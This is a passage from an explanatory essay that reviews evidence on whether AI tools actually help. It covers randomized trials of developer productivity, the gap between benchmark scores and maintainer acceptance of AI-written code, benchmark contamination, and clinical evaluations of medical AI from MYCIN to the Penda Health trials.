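Each developer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Another member of the project usually reviewed the finished code. The developers logged all their time on each job, including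 time spent on changes the reviewer asked for.

Most earlier experiments found that AI speeds programmers up, but this design avoids some of their weaknesses. In one experiment that reported a 56% speedup, developers wrote a very simple web server, which probably resembles a lot of the code in a model's training data. Other experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted. AI can raise those counts just by making code wordier or splitting one change into several.

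Becker and colleagues calculated the effect of AI as:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The raw result was 34%, meaning that tasks took about a third longer with AI allowed. But by chance the coin tosses had made the AI group's tasks slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Adjusting for difficulty brings the figure down to 19%, with a 95% confidence interval that METR (2026) gives as 2% to 39%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates work out like this:

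| Estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Measured result | 119 (from 102 to 139) |

The outside experts had a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or more for an accurate forecast, but their forecasts were further off than the developers'.

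### What the developers misjudged

The developers could tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but they were wrong about how AI affected the time tasks took. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition suggest why. Developers get clear feedback within hours on how long a job took. But they do each job only once, so they never learn how long it would have taken the other way.

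The measured times also came from the developers, who logged them after each task. Becker and colleagues had screen recordings to compare with the logs, and found a similar slowdown with other outcome measures. The developers' reports of how long each task took were usable, so the trial isn't evidence that people can't report on their own work. They were badly wrong about how long the tasks would have taken under other conditions.

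Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, so AI may also have made it easier without making it faster. Someone could reasonably prefer a slower tool for that reason, and they might be right that the tool is worth having even if they overestimate its speed.

### Why AI might have slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't decide about the other ten. One of the five was the developers' optimism, which could have led them to use AI on tasks where it didn't help. Another was that the developers knew their projects so well that AI could add little, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

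The projects were also large and old, and their developers knew things about them that nobody had written down. The AI was unreliable in this setting. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. In the recordings, when AI was allowed, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up and more of it writing prompts and checking the results.

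The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, so unfamiliarity with the tools may not explain the slowdown. These comparisons divide an already small group, though, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single one.

### How far the result extends

The interval from 2% to 39% covers the uncertainty in this particular trial, but not how much the result would change with other developers and projects. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to estimate that by assuming that the effects of AI vary between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. On this assumption, repeated trials could find that tasks take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. The probability that AI slows developers down on average is then between 66% and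 79%.

That is a good reason not to conclude from 16 people that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed programmers in general, and Becker and colleagues didn't conclude this. They say their result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They also note that people who rely heavily on AI may have been less willing to join the study.

The reanalysis weakens the finding about self-reports much less. The developers estimated AI's effect on their own tasks in this trial, so the accuracy of their estimates doesn't depend on what would happen in other trials. Their estimate of 20% less time is far outside the trial's interval, which includes only increases in time.

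### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

By late 2025, many programmers were using AI agents that could carry out a whole task, and the first trial's tools were out of date. METR had started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
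| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 of the original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates favor AI, but their intervals include zero. METR also considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to give up AI for half of their work. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours without it.

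Randomization can't correct this. It makes the two groups of submitted tasks similar to each other, but not to the tasks that developers held back. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to two hours each, so it reduces the total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be about 20%. If they hold back all four, it will be zero.

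Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they had been randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If people gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long the task had taken.

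METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates understate the benefit. This view rests partly on conversations with participants, the kind of evidence its first trial had discredited. The refusals are better evidence, because people gave up paid work to avoid coding without AI. But they are mainly evidence that developers valued the tools, and the developers in the first trial had also liked Cursor, which many kept using.

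One way around the problem is to let everyone use AI and compare two models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. Researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had up to eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

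Participants in this design couldn't hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the pilot covered only one task, which had an easily measured goal. It also couldn't show how much faster work is with either model than without AI.

### Being faster at things that matter less

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, how much they gained from AI. The median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of their work, for example by asking how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

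Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a working week making a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the week has 40 hours and the other 36 go on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, doing everything by hand would have taken:

36 + (30 × 4) = 156 hours

That is 3.9 times the hours actually worked. But without AI, this person would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth as much as eight hours of their ordinary work, they produced 44 hours' worth of value in a 40-hour week, which is 1.1 times as much as before.

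In separate work, METR distinguishes the gain on the tasks people did before AI, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. In the website example, these would be 1x, 3.9x and 1.1x. All three numbers are correct, so a manager who hears that AI has made someone "four times as productive" should ask what that person would have been doing without it.

The answers about value may still be too high. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff corrected their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, but they may have overcorrected or had different work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR found public examples of work by only two of them,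 and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Respondents also estimated how much AI had increased the value of their work in March 2025, and the median was 1.3 times. In the trial from that period, the developers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, which is equivalent to working about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.76). The two groups therefore had similar impressions of the same generation of tools. Only the trial measured the times, and its developers' impression was wrong.

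Some AI companies, including Anthropic, survey their own staff about AI's effect on their work. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers before individual employees. A manager sees what a team delivers and may be less influenced by how the work felt. But managers also have to guess what the team would have done without AI, so their answers would need checking too.

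### When code passes the tests

Automated tests check a model's work without relying on anyone's memory or imagination. For about two years, the standard test of AI programming was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem consists of a real bug report or request and the project's code from before anyone addressed it. The model writes a patch, or set of changes to the code, and a program then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some check whether the patch solves the problem, and others check that everything else still works.

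In a real project, a maintainer has to approve a patch before it goes into the code. METR paid four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches that had passed the tests. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, and it asked them to judge each one as they would in their normal work. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

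The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. So a rejection doesn't always mean a patch is bad, and METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

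After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

### How much the adjustment can bear

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers are inconsistent in only one direction. Let t be the true share of problems for which a model's patch is good enough, and f the share of inadequate patches that maintainers accept by mistake. Then:

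share accepted = 0.68t + f(1 − t)

If maintainers never accept an inadequate patch (f = 0) and the share accepted is 0.34, t is 0.5, which is METR's answer. If they wrongly accept one inadequate patch in ten (f = 0.1), t is 0.24/0.58, or about 0.41, and the adjustment would overstate AI's performance.

The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or about 0.07, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore correspond to an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR says its published intervals omit this uncertainty. The maintainers might also have recognized some of the human patches, since these were already part of their projects, which would make the 68% too high.

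None of this is likely to close a gap of 24 points. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the gap for the AI patches was much the same, so the maintainers' objections went beyond finishing touches.

The size of the gap in any one project is much less certain. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only scikit-learn had two reviewers, and they looked at different patches, so the study can't separate a project's standards from one reviewer's strictness. Either could explain the high figure for pytest.

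### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke a different part of the code. The most serious failures were patches that passed the tests but didn't properly fix the problem.

Some of these reasons matter more than others to someone who wants to use the model. A developer can often tidy up clumsy code in a few minutes and might be glad to have it. But a patch that only appears to fix a bug is worse than no patch if nobody notices the bug is still there.

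The reasons also show how a model can improve on the test without becoming much more useful to a maintainer. The share of patches that maintainers would accept barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 passed the tests on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed them, but its code for those problems was poor. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

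The gap becomes large when people convert scores into forecasts. METR often describes a model by its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers. The study is much weaker evidence about whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates improved more slowly than test scores across all five models, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR left out GPT-5, which wasn't the best model when it came out.

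METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer normally gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. But the review was lenient in some ways, since METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would usually demand. All five models are now more than a year old.

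The finding helps explain the slowdown in the 2025 trial, which seemed implausible because the best models of that time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. If about half of the successful patches needed more work before a maintainer would accept them, developers on projects with high standards would have had a lot of checking and rewriting to do.

### Why OpenAI dropped its own benchmark

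OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up an older benchmark. Experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three to each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified.

The company had reexamined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the instructions. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it chose another name. Other tests checked for features that the instructions didn't mention.

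The 59.4% figure covers only the problems in this audit, which OpenAI had picked because a strong model kept failing them. 59.4% of the audited problems is about 82, or 16% of the full set. If those 82 were all impossible, the highest score a model could legitimately get would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

Some models passed tests that they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of the original problems or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

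This evidence is more convincing because it counts against OpenAI's own benchmark and one of its own models. It also complicates METR's study, which assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. METR had checked this on a non-random sample of patches for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good patch. If the tests reject good patches more often than that, the true gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than 24 points. But maintainers also approved a smaller share of the patches that passed the tests than of the human patches, and that finding doesn't depend on the assumption.

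The audit also shows that expert review can miss faults. Three engineers had approved each of these problems in 2024. Later reviewers found the faults because they knew to look at problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed in testing. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page in the research group's benchmark directory, now labels the test "Flawed".

### Turning a maintainer's standard into a score

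If tests miss what maintainers care about, one remedy is to have maintainers write down their standards in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which sells an AI programmer named Devin, describe a benchmark that does this in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks some of them as blockers, meaning that they would refuse the patch if it failed any of these. The rest concern qualities such as readability, which wouldn't necessarily stop them from accepting it. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is:

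score = weight of the criteria met / total weight, or 0 if the patch fails any blocker

Suppose a task has three blockers worth two points each and four other criteria worth one point each. A patch that meets all the blockers and two of the other criteria scores 8/10, or 80%. A patch that meets everything except one blocker would also total eight points, but it scores zero because the maintainer wouldn't accept it.

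Programs check many of the criteria. One check runs the tests the model wrote on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. If they pass, they can't detect the bug. Another checks whether the patch changed files it should have left alone. For qualities such as style, a language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written description.

One task shows what this adds to ordinary tests. The model had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The output was identical, so a test of the output would have passed. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, meaning it must be fixed before the code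 is accepted.

To catch faulty criteria, the task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then tries to write a good solution that fails. OpenAI's audit suggests the second check is badly needed. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores rank them correctly.

In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from late October, introduced a version with larger tasks and more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. These are some of the scores on the new version and the one before it:

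| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November, scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the best result in its comparison. Version 2.0 separates the models much more clearly than version 1.1 did, and it also changes their order. SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on version 1.1 but trails both on version 2.0. A company choosing between those models would need to know whether its own work looks more like the old tasks or the new ones.

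Cognition publishes scores only for AI models, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that the model is half as good as a human programmer. Human patches might also do poorly on Cognition's benchmark. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 of Cognition's benchmark, the reference solution differs from the change that the project adopted, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle errors in the originals.

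Cognition keeps the tasks secret, so outsiders can't easily check the criteria. Epoch AI labels that version "Not enough info" in its directory entry, *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people measure AI programmers. A good independent check would be to give the same patches to maintainers who didn't write the criteria, without telling them who wrote each patch, and see whether they accept the ones with high scores.

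### What happens after the code is accepted

A maintainer's approval is still a prediction that the code will cause no trouble later, but records from companies that use AI can show what happened. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports figures from the analytics company Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per accepted change had all grown several times faster than developers' output.

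The review says that METR's second experiment left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but that estimate went from 19% more time with AI to 18% less. The Faros figures come from ordinary use with no randomly chosen comparison group, so something other than AI could have caused part of the change.

A rise in bugs per developer doesn't prove that the code got worse, because a developer who makes twice as many changes of the same quality will have twice as many bugs. More output can't explain a rise in incidents per change in the same way. Self-reports may also miss the extra reviewing time, because it falls on colleagues. A developer could be right that AI saves them an hour a day without knowing that a colleague spends two more hours reviewing as a result.

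A company could learn more by giving a new model to a random half of its teams a few months before the rest. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the company could compare each team's incidents and total working hours, including reviewers' hours.

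## Do answers that doctors rate highly lead to better care? Evidence from medicine

A medical AI system improves a patient's health only if the model has the relevant medical knowledge and gives a good answer about the case, a clinician or the patient acts on that answer, and the action helps. Exams can test the model's knowledge, and doctors can rate its answers. Researchers have plenty of evidence about exam scores and rated answers, less about what people do with the answers, and very little about the effect on patients' health.

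### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, using several hundred rules that its programmers had drawn up with specialists. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain that doctors often have to treat before the laboratory identifies the cause.

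MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment for every case from a written summary. The treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all ten without knowing who had written each one or that a program had taken part.

| Prescriber | Judgments of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism, out of 10 |
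|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5%. MYCIN beat the best of them by two judgments out of 80, all on the same ten cases, so the result shows only that it was about as good as the specialists.

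The last column is closer to an end outcome, because it depends on which organism the laboratory eventually found. In that column, the highest-rated specialist missed a treatable organism, while the lowest-rated missed none. But a doctor can avoid misses by prescribing several drugs at once, as the patients' own doctors often did. MYCIN missed nothing while prescribing more selectively.

Yu and colleagues attributed this partly to consistency, since a rare disease stays in the program once someone has entered it. Meehl had given similar reasons for the success of formulas. But people had already taken the patients' histories and written the summaries, and nobody treated a patient on MYCIN's advice. The paper did not settle whether practicing doctors would accept the program, what it would cost, how it would affect patients or what its legal position would be.

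Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care. It had practical problems that a blinded rating of finished prescriptions could not have revealed. It wasn't connected to patients' records, so a doctor had to type in answers to its questions, which could take half an hour. Few wards had a suitable computer, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a bad prescription.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

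In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to The New Republic.

Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that they earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US government projection that employment in radiology will grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations.

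These figures refute the advice to stop training radiologists, but they don't show whether AI or radiologists read scans better. Hinton may have been right that AI would do better on at least one kind of scan. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, cites a study in which AI alone read chest X-rays more accurately than radiologists did, whether or not they had its help. But radiologists do more than read images, and an aging population needs more scans. Hinton later said that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and misjudged the timing, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thought the general direction was right, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate.

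Hinton was an expert on neural networks, not radiology. He was well placed to predict how accurately software would classify images, but a radiologist would have known much more about the rest of the job.

### Watson for Oncology and the Epic sepsis model

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, and IBM promoted it partly on how often it agreed with specialists. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared its recommendations for 638 breast cancer cases with the decisions of a tumor board, a panel of specialists who decide on treatment together, at a hospital in Bangalore, India. Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended", and the researchers counted agreement if the board's choice was in either of the first two groups.

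By that definition, Watson's answers agreed with 73% of the board's original decisions. The board then reviewed the cases where they differed again without seeing which choice was Watson's, partly to allow for treatments that had become available in the meantime. Agreement rose to 93%.

A high agreement rate shows that a program's advice resembles the experts' advice, but not that the program is better than the experts, because every disagreement lowers the program's score. The study also didn't measure whether patients lived longer. In 2018 the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson.

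The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor criticized came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic medical records, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the tool against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the tool flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis. It missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about seven out of eight alerts were false alarms. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms, and it would not have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

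The tool also added little to what doctors were already doing. Only 183 of the patients it flagged had sepsis and had not received antibiotics promptly. The study didn't test whether the tool improved patients' health, because it didn't compare patients whose doctors saw the alerts with patients whose doctors didn't. Its results were still enough to show that hospitals shouldn't have relied on the seller's figure.

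### From actors to real patients

AMIE is a medical chatbot from Google that interviews patients about their symptoms. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier tests in which trained actors played the patients. In those tests, AMIE's diagnostic reasoning was comparable to that of primary care doctors, and better in some respects.

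Real patients may be anxious, vague or wrong, unlike actors, who know their symptoms and describe them in a fairly standard way. Brodeur and colleagues, many of them from Google, therefore had 100 real patients chat with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. A doctor watched every conversation and could interrupt it. Eight weeks after each appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records. Three clinicians also rated the possible diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the patient's doctor, without knowing who had produced them.

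AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate their treatment plans were, but they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

However, the doctors had received AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before they saw the patient. This may have improved their own lists, which would make AMIE look weaker by comparison. It may also have influenced the final diagnosis in the records, which would make AMIE look more accurate. The study can't show how the doctors would have done without AMIE's help.

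No supervisor had to stop a conversation, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out an occasional serious problem. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

So the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, even among these relatively easy patients. The study excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental health problems, and included only people who could use a computer and whose main language was English. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients' health benefited. Brodeur and colleagues present it as a test of feasibility, and it is good evidence of feasibility.

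### When people consult the model themselves

Millions of people now ask chatbots about their symptoms with no doctor involved. In the Oxford-led trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in medical scenarios, such as having a sudden severe headache on a night out. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

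When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to roughly 47% of cases. People using a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

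The conversations show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 95% |
| Mentioned during the person's conversation with the model | 69% |
| Named in the person's final answer | under 35% |

The 69% is the average for the three models. Some relevant conditions never came up because people left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

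The larger loss came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of those were correct. People without medical training had to choose among them, and 39% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, hardly better than the models' suggestions.

The trial also tested whether evaluations without human participants would have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same topics as the scenarios were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. When AI programs played the patients, the results were too high and only weakly related to those from real people.

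These participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions. The models are also old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots. But a new model's high exam score wouldn't show that the problem had gone away, because the older models had high exam scores too.

Doctors can also gain little from a model that diagnoses well on its own. Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

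### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training instead of a full medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green light means no concerns, yellow means advice is available, and red means the clinician has to read a warning before continuing.

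*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to about half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians then graded the notes from 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI or that the study was about AI.

In the main period of the study, the panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, or one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits. The treatment figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. Only 36 of the 57 clinicians who had the tool answered a survey, but all 36 said it had improved their care.

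Patients didn't report a clear benefit. About eight days after their visit, 3.8% of the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, but a company would have little reason to exaggerate a finding of no clear benefit.

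*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later randomized trial that focused mainly on patients' health. Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They phoned the patients after three and 14 days. Two physicians who didn't know which group the patient was in reviewed each reported problem and decided whether the treatment had failed. Failures included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

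| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalization or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients to the control group and 90 to the AI group. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit.

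Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as for notes written without AI, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the trial found no significant change in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever.

Clinicians often didn't take good advice. Reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice to follow or ignore the advice was justified in only 28.4% of these visits.

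One of Penda's clinicians told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her recognize a child's condition that she would have missed "on any other day." A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Her account is compatible with the trial's estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A tool could help a few patients a great deal without a trial of this size detecting it. But clinicians remember such cases more easily than visits in which an alert distracted them, so their accounts can't show whether the tool helps overall.

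### How many patients a trial needs

Most patients at a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, which makes a health benefit hard to detect. Suppose an outcome occurs in a share p of patients without AI and a share q with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many patients:

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

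The number grows quickly as the difference shrinks, because the difference is squared. The table applies the formula to figures like those from Penda.

| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment error, as graded by physicians | 57% | 50% | about 800 |
| Treatment failure, if AI halves it | 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| Treatment failure, if it falls by an eighth | 2% | 1.75% | about 46,000 |
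| Hospitalization or death | 0.4% | 0.3% | about 55,000 |

Real trials need more patients than this, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, but the tool removed only about an eighth of treatment errors. Even if every failure had resulted from a treatment error, this would have reduced failures from 2% to 1.75%, a difference the trial was far too small to detect. Its organizers considered extending it, but learned that they would need more than 100,000 patients to study rare events such as deaths.

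Health outcomes are also slow to appear. Untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke ten years later, which a 14-day trial would not detect. By the time the results are in, the software has usually changed. Penda's trial ended in July 2025 and its results came out a year later, when GPT-4o was already well behind the newest models.

### Can graded errors stand in for health?

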